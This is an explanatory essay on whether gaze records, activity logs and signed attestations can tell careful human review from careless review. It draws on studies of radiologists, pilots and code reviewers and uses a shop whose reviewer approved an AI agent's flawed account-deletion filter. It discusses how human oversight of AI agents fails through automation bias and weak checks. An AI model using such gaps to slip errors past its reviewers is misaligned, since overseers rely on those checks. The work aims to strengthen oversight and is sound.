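In the 1970s, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and colleagues tracked the eyes of radiologists who were searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. When a radiologist missed a nodule, the gaze record showed whether they had looked at it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains how Kundel and Nodine sorted the misses:

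| Kind of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition error | Rested there for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% |
| Decision error | Rested there for more than 600 milliseconds | About 45% |

2.8 degrees is about three centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. In a recognition error, the radiologist looks at the nodule but doesn't pick it out from the background. In a decision error, the nodule seems to hold their attention, but they dismiss it as harmless.

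Radiologists therefore looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. The proportions depend on the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors made up a fairly small share in one study of lung CT scans, while in a study of virtual flights through the colon, failing to look at a growth was almost never why radiologists missed it.

*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off of 600 milliseconds may put misses in the wrong category. The cut-off would work even less well for the shop. The filter takes about five seconds to read, so a reviewer who looked at it for two seconds might not have finished it. They would still count as having made a decision error, as if they had thought about refunds and decided that refunds didn't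 matter. Even a reviewer who read every word could have approved the deletion without thinking of refunds, because the filter doesn't mention them.

### What a gaze record can rule out

Like an interaction log, a gaze record is better evidence of what a reviewer didn't read than of what they did. It is also more reliable than the reviewer's memory. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A reviewer who sincerely says "I looked at the filter" may therefore only be assuming they did because it would have been sensible.

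The inference is stronger for text than for pictures, because people can notice things in a picture without looking straight at them. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, viewers saw chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation. They still detected some nodules five degrees from where they were looking, though detection fell by half. Radiologists can even tell normal from abnormal mammograms at better than chance after a quarter of a second, too short to move their eyes, although they can't say where the abnormality is. The shop's reviewer might notice a large red warning from the corner of their eye, but they couldn't read a database filter that way.

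The tracker must also have been working. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* (Kok, Niehorster and colleagues, 2024) used a laboratory tracker, which was recalibrated if students thought it was off. Even so, only 34 of the 52 students who saw recordings of their own gaze had data that met the study's strict standard, which included an error below one degree and less than 20% of the data missing. A gap in the recording looks much like a failure to look, so the shop would need to store the tracker's error and missing periods with every gaze record. Otherwise, it could accuse a reviewer of ignoring a filter they had read while the tracker was failing to detect their eyes.

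People can skip part of what they are reviewing without being careless. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue in CT scans, but the parts they searched contained 75% of the nodules. Experts generally look at less of an image than beginners do because they have learned where problems occur. Kok and colleagues found no relation between how much of the X-ray the students looked at and how well they did on the final test. Showing students which areas they had searched didn't improve their results either, which is some evidence against warning reviewers about parts of a request they haven't viewed. But these students were beginners looking for faint spots, and a reviewer who has skipped a written rule might benefit more from a reminder.

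### A gorilla in the lungs

The best-known case of looking without seeing comes from Drew, Võ and Wolfe's *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), in which 24 radiologists searched five lung CT scans for nodules while an eye tracker followed their gaze. A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body, that the radiologist scrolls back and forth through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into five slices of the last scan.

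Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't notice the gorilla, though 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Presumably the four who noticed it had looked at it too, in which case only a quarter of the 16 radiologists who looked at it noticed it.

Wu and Wolfe report that the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla spent nearly six seconds on the slices that contained it and looked directly at it for an average of 329 milliseconds. If that average counts the eight who never looked at it as zero, the other 12 averaged about 550 milliseconds. Wu and Wolfe think most of the misses were recognition errors. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white spots and didn't recognize a large dark shape.

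Radiologists miss real diseases that they aren't looking for, as well as unrealistic targets like the gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 33 of them failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan. In another study, 40 nursing students monitored a simulated patient who was going into shock from loss of blood and fluid, and 26 of them looked at the relevant vital signs for at least a fifth of a second but did nothing about the problem.

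The nursing study's original analysis counted looking at the vital signs as noticing. Hults and colleagues rejected that measure and used the students' response instead, because people can look directly at something unexpected and not report it. A shop that treated a fixation on the filter as proof of a check would make the same mistake. A reviewer trying to confirm the two-year cut-off, much like a radiologist searching for nodules, might look at a row marked "refund pending" without noticing it.

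### Reading scans with AI

The agent had already proposed which accounts to delete, which could also have influenced the shop's reviewer. Similarly, radiologists increasingly decide whether to call a patient back after AI software has marked suspicious areas on the scan.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms with and without AI support. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. A part of the breast counted as covered if it was within 2.5 degrees of a point where the radiologist's gaze rested.

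| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Cancers caught | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |

The accuracy score is the chance that a radiologist rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy case. It improved significantly, and so did the time spent on the cancers. The changes in cancers caught, healthy women cleared and reading time could have been due to chance.

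The radiologists became more accurate while looking at less of the breast. An auditor judging them by coverage would have concluded that they were reading less well. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggested that low AI scores reassured radiologists about normal cases, while high scores made them look again. She also warned that relying too much on wrong suggestions could cause radiologists to miss cancers.

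*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, read the same cases with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median share of these that readers caught fell from 71% (10 of the 14) without AI to 39% (between five and six) with it.

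Their eye movements changed far less. On the same cancers, the readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it. The difference is statistically significant, but it is only about one fixation fewer in 30 seconds. (Both rates are well below the usual three or four a second, presumably because the software counted only some fixations.) The rate doesn't show where the readers looked. They might have skipped the cancers the second time, or looked at them and moved on because the AI hadn't flagged them.

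The AI may not have caused the whole drop. The set also included 14 cases in which the AI had raised a false alarm, and readers correctly cleared more of these with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). If they had simply followed its marks, they should have cleared fewer. The AI reading always came second, and by then readers may have become less willing to call anyone back, which would also have lowered the number of cancers they caught. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the AI.

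Together with the results from Gommers and colleagues, the study still makes it hard to conclude much from a narrower or slower search. Searching less widely may be efficient when the AI is right and dangerous when it is wrong, and the gaze record alone doesn't show whether the AI was right.

A pilot study with three radiologists shows how much an average can hide. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), the radiologists viewed 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes supposedly drawn by an AI and then, at least two weeks later, without the boxes. The researchers had placed the boxes to mark 80% of the 120 nodules and masses. Twelve of the unmarked nodules were on X-rays with no box.

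| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 11 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Median reading time, without boxes | 10.2 s | 4.4 s | 8.6 s |
| Median reading time, with boxes | 14.6 s | 5.2 s | 13.2 s |
| Median share of the lungs covered, without boxes | 68% | 47% | 62% |
| Median share of the lungs covered, with boxes | 86% | 53% | 74% |
| Caught of the 12 nodules on X-rays with no box, without boxes | 7 | 8 | 5 |
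| Caught of the same 12, in the session with boxes | 8 | 2 | 7 |

Together, the three radiologists caught 20 of 36 without the boxes and 17 of 36 in the session with them. Radiologist 2 accounted for the whole decline, falling from eight to two, while the other two improved slightly. Radiologist 2 seems to have treated a missing box as a sign that the lungs were clear.

The gaze data would hardly have revealed this. With the boxes, all three radiologists, including Radiologist 2, read for longer and looked at more of the lungs. These figures come from X-rays on which the box was right, so they don't show what Radiologist 2 did on the other 12. An auditor might have been suspicious anyway, because Radiologist 2 read much faster than the others and looked at so little of the lungs. But without the boxes, Radiologist 2 caught the largest share of nodules, raised the most false alarms, and was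 about as accurate overall as the other two.

The study had three readers and 12 X-rays, so the numbers for each person are unreliable. Matsumoto and colleagues also had to drop about a seventh of the paired readings from their main gaze analysis because the tracker had captured too little in one session or the other. They accepted a reading if the tracker had captured just over half of it. That may be reasonable for an average, but it would be a poor basis for saying that a particular person never looked at a particular spot.

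### Programmers looking for bugs

Reviewing an agent's filter is more like reading code than reading an X-ray. One of the earliest eye-tracking studies of code review was Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues' *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (2006). Five graduate students had up to five minutes to review each of six C programs, which were 12 to 23 lines long and had one planted defect each. They tended to read the whole program quickly, looking at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time, before returning to the parts that bothered them.

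Uwano and colleagues measured how long each student took to look at 80% of the lines, which they treated as the first scan, and compared this with how long the student took to find the defect. Students who rushed the scan tended to find the defect later, sometimes taking 2.5 times as long as average. Those who scanned more slowly generally found it faster than average, even though their total time included the scan. A careful first reading may help reviewers choose where to look next.

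The result is about how quickly the students found the defect, since they stopped once they found it. It doesn't show that scanning for longer helps people find more defects, and five students reading tiny programs are too few to justify a rule for anyone's job. Students may also have scanned a program differently because they understood it well.

Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) used much more realistic code in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*. They gave 21 programmers bug reports from three large open-source programs. The programmers had up to half an hour to find each bug by reading the code without running it. Only about 18% of the answers identified the right line with sound reasoning, although about 38% were at least close.

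Programmers who failed had still looked at the faulty line, but those who succeeded went back to it or spent longer on it. Daydreaming doesn't seem to have caused the failures. A question popped up every five minutes about what the programmer had just been thinking, and in 91% of the answers they said they were focused on the task.

One of the bugs closely resembles the shop's. A program released the memory for a device without first releasing the memory for a switch attached to it, so the switch's memory was lost. The line that releases the device is normal code. To see the problem, the programmer had to know about the switch and realise that its memory should have been released first, just as the shop's reviewer had to know about refunds. An eye tracker can show that someone looked at the line, but not whether they thought about what was missing.

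Programmers can also change where they look without changing what they decide. In Yabesi, Amini and colleagues' *An Eye for Trust* (2026), 37 students reviewed patches to a Java program, some labelled high priority and others low priority. The label changed how long they took and how they spread their attention, but not whether they accepted the patch. This is weak evidence because the paper describes its method inconsistently in places, for example by naming two different eye trackers. If the result holds up, it is roughly the reverse of the mammogram result, in which decisions changed a great deal and one measure of gaze hardly changed.

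### Pilots and the autopilot's mode

Airline pilots supervise automation, and a cockpit display shows them which mode the autopilot is in. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study in which 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while researchers tracked their eyes. At several points, the researchers created problems that the pilots could catch by watching the automation.

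Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe one of these problems. During cruise, the automation was in a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft would not start its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was on in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

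If the four pilots who got it right also looked at the display, then 13 pilots looked and four of them (31%) acted. None of the seven who didn't look acted. So looking probably mattered, but most of the pilots who looked still got it wrong.

The nine pilots may have missed the mode's name, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what the mode would do. The gaze record is the same either way, so after the flight the researchers also tested what the pilots knew about the modes. The shop's reviewer could likewise skim over the filter's conditions, or read them all without knowing that customers who are owed a refund are in the same table as everyone else.

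Mumaw and Billman list other reasons why a pilot may look at a display without paying attention to it. The pilot may be listening to the radio or thinking about a holiday. They suggest that the right control action may be the "gold standard" for judging whether a pilot was aware of a problem, because a pilot who corrects the mode must usually have seen and understood it. This test works less well for agents' requests, because the right action is usually to approve, and a reviewer who understood nothing would also approve.

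### Judging a single approval

These studies are small, but a few participants are enough to show that experts can look directly at something and miss it, and this happened in hospitals, in cockpits and in work on code. The small samples are a bigger problem for using gaze to identify a good review. That would require a gaze pattern that reliably separates people who understood from people who didn't, and the evidence for one is thin and partly contradictory.

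A long look at the evidence does not by itself show that the reviewer understood it. Programmers who found the bug tended to spend longer on the faulty line than those who missed it. But Kok and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looked longer at places where they missed an abnormality than at places where they correctly found one. Ten seconds on the shop's filter could therefore mean that the reviewer was working through its conditions or was confused by them. Even if one of these were more common on average, the investigator could not be sure which was true of this reviewer that afternoon.

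The record might be more useful for helping reviewers recall what they were thinking. When Uwano and colleagues asked students what they had been thinking during a review, the students gave general answers, such as that they had read the main function first. After seeing a replay of their eye movements, they gave specific answers. One student said they hadn't checked a loop's condition, and another said they had assumed a line was correct because it was written in a typical way. An investigator could do the same with the shop's reviewer, though a reviewer who faces blame would have more reason than a student in an experiment to invent a good explanation.

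For most approvals, an eye tracker would add little to a cheaper interaction log. Gaze data helps when the filter was one of several things on screen throughout and the investigator needs to know whether the reviewer ever looked at it. A reliable recording can show that they didn't, but if they did, the investigator still has to find out how they understood it.

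## Can activity logs tell a careful review from a careless one?

Most approval software could easily keep an interaction log. The log helps an auditor judge a review only if careful and careless reviewers leave different traces in it. To test this, researchers need reviews of work known to contain a mistake, so that they can compare the logs of reviewers who caught it with the logs of those who missed it. Catching the mistake is an imperfect measure of care, since careful reviewers sometimes miss things and careless ones sometimes get lucky, but it is probably the best measure available.

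### Code with a hidden defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people produce six small Python functions with a coding agent. The agent put its code straight into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Each function had to pass an automatic check before they could submit it. The instructions warned them that this check covered only basic functionality.

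The researchers had decided in advance which code would be wrong. For each participant, the agent's first version was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the available automatic checks do not reveal.

One of the silent defects is similar to the shop's mistake. The function was supposed to calculate each member's total from charges, refunds and cancellations, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

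Of the 72 silent-defect tasks, 71 had a usable result:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28 (39%).

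Very few people skipped checking altogether. The largest drop is between the first two rows, because in 23 tasks participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. One participant said they assumed the code was correct because the test cases and the automatic check had both passed. In five other tasks, participants had the revealing result in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

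### How much each trace is worth

An auditor who finds a check in the log needs to know how much it should change their opinion of the review. One way to measure this is to divide the share of successful reviews that contain the trace by the share of failed reviews that contain it. A ratio of 1 means that the trace is useless, because it is equally common in both. Dissanayake and colleagues don't calculate these ratios, but they follow from the counts:

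```
any extra check:               (28/28) / (37/43) = 1.2
evidence exposing the defect:  (26/28) / (9/43)  = 4.4
```

The same calculation works for checks aimed at one of the task's requirements. For each trace, the last column gives the share of tasks with that trace that ended in a fix. Among all tasks, 39% ended in a fix.

| Trace | In the 28 successes | In the 43 failures | Ratio | Share fixed |
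|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any extra check | 28 (100%) | 37 (86%) | 1.2 | 43% |
| Check aimed at a requirement | 26 (93%) | 14 (33%) | 2.9 | 65% |
| Evidence exposing the defect | 26 (93%) | 9 (21%) | 4.4 | 74% |

The auditor therefore learns almost nothing from knowing that someone made an extra check. They learn much more from the presence or absence of evidence that exposes the defect, since only 2 of the 36 tasks without it ended in a fix. The numbers are small, and even if each participant's two tasks are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of 4.4 runs from about 2.5 to 8.

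The ratios matter more when most reviewers miss the error. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, testers caught it 13.6% of the time. If the same ratios applied there, which is a big assumption, an extra check would raise the chance that a tester had caught it to about 15%, and revealing evidence would raise it to about 41%.

A live log doesn't contain the stronger trace. The people who classified the checks knew what the defect was, so they could see that a test with a refund mattered and a test with a cancellation didn't. The software would have recorded both as code that the participant ran on their own input. Even knowing the defect, the researchers had to use judgment to classify what participants did. A second researcher independently coded 24% of the data and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

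The ratio of 4.4 is also high partly because a person usually has to see evidence of a defect before fixing it, so the trace is nearly part of the success it predicts.

Someone investigating after the 312 customers have complained is in a better position, because the fault in the filter is already known. If the log kept the reviewer's queries and their results, the investigator can check whether any query would have exposed the fault. That check distinguishes a reviewer who never thought of refunds from one who got the number 312 and misread it.

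Live software might come close to the middle row of the table, because it could compare the tests with a written list and report any requirements nobody had tested. One participant in the study did this unaided, noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters. But the ratio of 2.9 comes from human coders who knew the defect, so a program would probably do worse. If the shop had never written down its refund rule, the program would have nothing to compare the tests with.

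Another possibility is mutation testing, in which software makes many slightly altered copies of the code and counts how many of them change the results of the reviewer's tests. This would give little credit for rerunning an example that passes however the code handles refunds. However, mutation testing measures only how well the tests catch the kinds of mistake that the software introduces.

The change between the two halves of the experiment is perhaps the best argument against counting checks. Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had done, and then did three more. They made extra checks in 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first half and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They had become better at choosing what to check and at interpreting the results. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but a manager who tracked the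 number of checks would not have seen it.

Even reviewers' ratings of their own skill were more informative than an extra check. The seven participants who called themselves advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. These percentages are rough because the groups were so small.

### Time, pauses and confidence

Time on the task separated the two groups more clearly. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. But someone who finds a defect then has to spend time repairing it and testing the repair. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how long participants took to recognise the defect, so it is unclear how much of the extra five minutes came before the discovery.

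A minimum time would also work badly across different tasks, because participants sometimes did worse on functions they spent longer reviewing. Of the six functions, they spent the least time on the one that ignored refunds, an average of 6.1 minutes, and 9 of 12 fixed it. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, and only 1 of 12 fixed it.

Participants also paused more when they fixed the silent defect, spending 62% of the task without typing, compared with 42.5% when they didn't fix it. The rate of keystrokes, the number of deletions, and the speed and distance of the cursor did not differ clearly between the two cases. Participants probably stopped typing to read and think, although this can't be confirmed from the log.

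This is a problem for software that removes idle time. Epic's rule counts only gaps of under five seconds, so it would discard many of the pauses that distinguished good reviews in this study. A longer limit would keep those pauses but would also count some breaks as review time. The result may not apply to approvals anyway, because someone reviewing a deletion might type nothing, and both careful and careless reviews would then consist entirely of pauses.

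Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. Overall, those who fixed the defect made fewer fixations per minute than those who did not (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and not the other made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect differences between people rather than how they reviewed a particular piece of code. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch were no better at identifying successful reviews, and mostly showed people calming down as the session went on.

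Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying failures. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more helpful, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. Among the 16 people with one success and one failure, the thoroughness rating was 0.9 points higher for the success. But people who usually rated themselves as thorough did not generally spend longer or run more code than others. If the shop uses a measure like this, it should compare each reviewer's score with their own usual score, not with other reviewers' scores.

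How carefully someone reviews may also depend on what they saw just beforehand. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, a single request that went well could make a careful reviewer careless within minutes.

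These results all come from short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more in a serious task. The catch rate also varied from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. The exact ratios will differ elsewhere, but people doing other kinds of work also miss errors in things they have checked.

### Operators who opened every reading

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When part of the system breaks, an automated aid suggests a diagnosis. The operator can accept it or first check tank levels, flow rates and graphs. These readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and then they appear for ten seconds, so the task produces an unusually clean log of what the operator examined. Most diagnoses can be verified with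 two to four particular readings, so the experimenters know exactly which ones a careful operator should open.

This is the ideal version of the shop's five-item list. Seeing a reading always leaves a click in the log, and the list contains everything needed to catch the mistake.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students on the system and warned them to check every diagnosis before accepting it. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students accepted it. Six of them had skipped at least one of the readings needed to check it, while the other five had opened them all.

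The program stopped as soon as each student had decided, and the researchers asked the student what the readings had shown. Four of the five seemed to have clicked through without taking in what they saw. The fifth had apparently noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway. A click log would be the same in both cases, although the four needed to pay attention and the fifth needed a reason to doubt the aid.

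These figures put a rough upper limit on the value of full coverage. If all 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading, full coverage would appear in 100% of successes and 5 of 11 failures (45%), a ratio of 2.2. The ratio would be lower if some of the 77 had skipped a reading. A ratio of 2.2 is more useful than knowing that somebody made an extra check of some kind, but this task strongly favored coverage.

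Click records showed a difference between students that decision times did not. Some students had seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. When it later gave correct diagnoses, these students opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had never seen it fail. Decision times did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Students who had seen an early mistake were also less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis at the end (2 of 44, compared with 9 of 44). This doesn't show that their more thorough checking protected them, because the checking figures cover only the half of the students who worked with the aid for longest. In that half, two students who had seen an early mistake accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with three who had not, which is no real difference.

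Still, there is decent evidence that opening the readings helps. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which operators accepted a wrong diagnosis, 21% of them in one and 75% in the other. The operators who accepted it had generally checked less, and only a minority of the operators who had checked everything made the mistake.

People can check carefully in one part of a job and carelessly in another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, some of the 24 participants experienced an alarm that failed to go off. They then trusted the alarm less, but still trusted the same system's diagnoses as much as before. Similarly, a reviewer at the shop who has learned to check payments may still approve deletions without checking them. Hiring more experienced reviewers might not solve this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*,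 a review of the research, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

### Pathologists' viewing patterns

Pathologists' viewing logs offer a larger test. In *An analysis of pathologists viewing processes*, Ghezloo, Wang and colleagues (2022) had 32 pathologists diagnose digital skin biopsies in sets of 36. An expert panel had already agreed on the right diagnosis for each biopsy and marked its most important region.

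The recordings covered 1,073 interpretations. Nofallah, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images*, give the relationship between each viewing habit and a correct diagnosis, after adjustment for the pathologist's experience and qualifications:

| Viewing habit | Odds ratio for a correct diagnosis | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More variation in zoom | 1.37 | 1.11 to 1.68 |
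| Larger share of time on the experts' region | 1.35 | 1.07 to 1.69 |
| Longer total time | 1.33 | 1.09 to 1.62 |
| Higher average zoom | 1.26 | 1.03 to 1.54 |
| More moving around at a fixed zoom | 1.21 | 1.00 to 1.47 |
| More zooming in several times in a row | 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.92 |

An odds ratio of 1.33 is a modest effect. The ratios are presumably for an increase of one standard deviation. If so, a pathologist with a 50% chance of being right would have a 57% chance after a fairly large increase in viewing time. That is enough to matter in a training course, but many quick diagnoses would still be right and many slow ones wrong.

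Some of these habits would make poor targets. Higher and more varied zoom was associated with greater accuracy once the analysis accounted for experience, but pathologists with specialist qualifications in skin pathology tended to use lower and less varied zoom. Scoring pathologists on their zoom would therefore tend to give these specialists lower scores.

In another kind of biopsy, total viewing time barely distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses. *Machine learning classification of diagnostic accuracy in pathologists interpreting breast biopsies* (Brunyé, Booth and colleagues, 2024) recorded 140 pathologists, mostly trainees, who each reviewed 14 slides in a session. They spent an average of 98 seconds on slides they diagnosed correctly and 102 seconds on those they got wrong. However, they spent an average of 39% of their viewing time on the critical region when they got the diagnosis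 right, compared with 24% when they got it wrong.

Brunyé and colleagues then trained a program to predict from 30 measures of viewing whether the diagnosis was right. They tested it on 906 reviews that they had kept out of the training data:

| | Program predicted "right" | Program predicted "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis was right | 282 | 101 |
| Diagnosis was wrong | 71 | 452 |

The program was correct 81% of the time, compared with 58% for guessing "wrong" for every review. Calculated as before, the ratio for a prediction of "right" is (282/383) / (71/523), or about 5.4, which is higher than the ratio for defect-revealing evidence in the coding experiment. The program also did about equally well without data on which region was critical. If it works as well as it seems to, the shop could use it to measure review quality without knowing the answer.

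The program may have learned to recognise slides rather than careful viewing. The 3,017 reviews covered only 32 slides, about 94 reviews per slide, and the paper doesn't say that the training and test data used different slides or different pathologists. The program's most important measures included the distances between the places where a pathologist lingered, which depend partly on how the tissue is laid out. If most pathologists got slide 17 wrong, for example, a program could score well by identifying the slide from these distances and predicting an error, without detecting how carefully anyone had viewed it.

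Giving the program each slide's difficulty and correct diagnosis raised its accuracy only from 81% to 83%. Brunyé and colleagues take the small gain as a sign that the method should work on other slides. But the gain would also be small if the viewing pattern already gave the program most of that information. Testing the program on slides and pathologists not used to train it would settle this.

The shop would face this problem on every request, because it would not have 94 earlier reviews of the same filter. Also, of the 553 reviews that the program labelled as wrong, 101 were right. That error rate would be acceptable if the label only triggered a second opinion, but not if it went into a staff member's personnel file. Brunyé and colleagues say that their models aren't ready for clinical decision support.

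### Speed, coverage and file order in code review

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied programmers who reviewed their own work as part of a training method. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers adjusted for programmer ability. A rate of 200 lines an hour or less, or at least 18 seconds a line, worked well. At that rate, a three-line filter would take at least 54 seconds to review, so the shop's reviewer, who had it open for six seconds, was going far too fast.

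Yet code reviews at the recommended speed found only a little over half of the defects. As with the spacecraft readings, a log can show that a review was too quick to be any good, but it can't show that a review done at a suitable pace caught the defects.

The best-known evidence on review coverage is about whole projects. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh and colleagues (2014) measured the share of changes to each component that had been reviewed. They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation in reviews with up to five. This fits the idea that questions and discussion are better evidence than the mere fact of a review. But components that attract little discussion may differ in other ways, and an average over hundreds of changes can't show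 whether a particular reviewer read a file.

The order of the files matters too. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan et al., 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files near the top received more comments than files further down. The researchers then ran an experiment with 106 participants and two planted defects, switching the positions of the two files that contained them. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, but position made no difference for the other.

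A reviewer may therefore open every file and still give the last one less attention. The log should record the order in which the screen showed the evidence, because otherwise an investigator might blame the reviewer for a weakness in the layout. If the filter was the fifth item on the shop's approval screen, the shop could easily try moving it to the top.

### Whether the log gets the times right

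Any measure of speed or viewing time depends on accurate logs, and hospitals have tested theirs against human observers. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared the log with observers' notes from 101 clinic visits. On average, the doctors' login times differed by only 0.2 minutes between the two sources, and their logoff times by 0.3 minutes.

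Some visits had larger errors than these averages, in both directions. The standard deviations were 1.5 and 1.9 minutes, so the two records of a single visit could easily be a couple of minutes apart. Observer error may explain some of that difference. The researchers also adjusted their rules for reading the log after comparing it with these same visits, so accuracy on new visits could be worse.

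The log missed some of the work, leaving gaps that the researchers call "black holes". One is the time between the doctor entering the room and logging in, which averaged 2.6 minutes according to the study's table and 4.6 according to its text. To estimate how long visits lasted, the researchers filled each gap with a random value from the range the observers had seen. This is a sensible way to compare averages for hundreds of visits, but doing it in the record of one person's review would amount to making up evidence.

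Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* that hospital logs can count time after a doctor has walked away, and can also miss time when the doctor has several windows open at once. The shop's logs could similarly miss time when a reviewer keeps the refund policy open in a second window.

Researchers also measure time in ways that are hard to compare. In the review by Rule and colleagues, 58 articles reported how long people had actively used a health record, and 24 did not explain what counted as active use. Seventeen studies that devised their own measures reported at least one such time, but only five used the same definition and unit, such as minutes per day, as another study.

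Eight articles in that review validated their measures by comparing them with things like working hours, screen recordings, and people's own reports of their time. None of these comparisons tests whether the log can distinguish careful from careless reading.

There is a little evidence that opening the record affects patients. Huilgol and colleagues cite a study in which emergency doctors' review of earlier notes led to a 6% reduction in patients returning to hospital within seven days. They also cite a study in which more time spent reviewing records was associated with longer waits for a decision about the patient. Doctors may well read more when a case is complicated, so it is hard to tell from review time alone whether the doctor was careful or the case was difficult.

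The shop has an easier job than a hospital because the request and the approval both pass through its own software, which can time them to the second. The software still doesn't record what reviewers do outside it. A four-minute call to the accounts department about refunds might be the most useful check of the day, but in the log it would look the same as a coffee break.

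## Do signed checks match what was done?

A reviewer who phones the accounts department can write "Called accounts, no refunds pending" in the log. That note is an attestation, a person's signed or ticked statement that they did a check. Attestations take little effort and can cover work that software doesn't record, but they give later readers no evidence beyond the reviewer's own statement. Testing their reliability requires a second record of the same checks that doesn't depend on the person who signed. Aviation and medicine have a few such records.

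### The crash at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, while trying to take off and caught fire. All seven people on board died. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still while the aircraft is parked so that wind can't damage them.

The manufacturer's checklist includes a check that would have revealed the problem. After starting the engines, one of the pilots moves all three sets of control surfaces as far as they will go in each direction. The surfaces won't move properly with the gust lock on.

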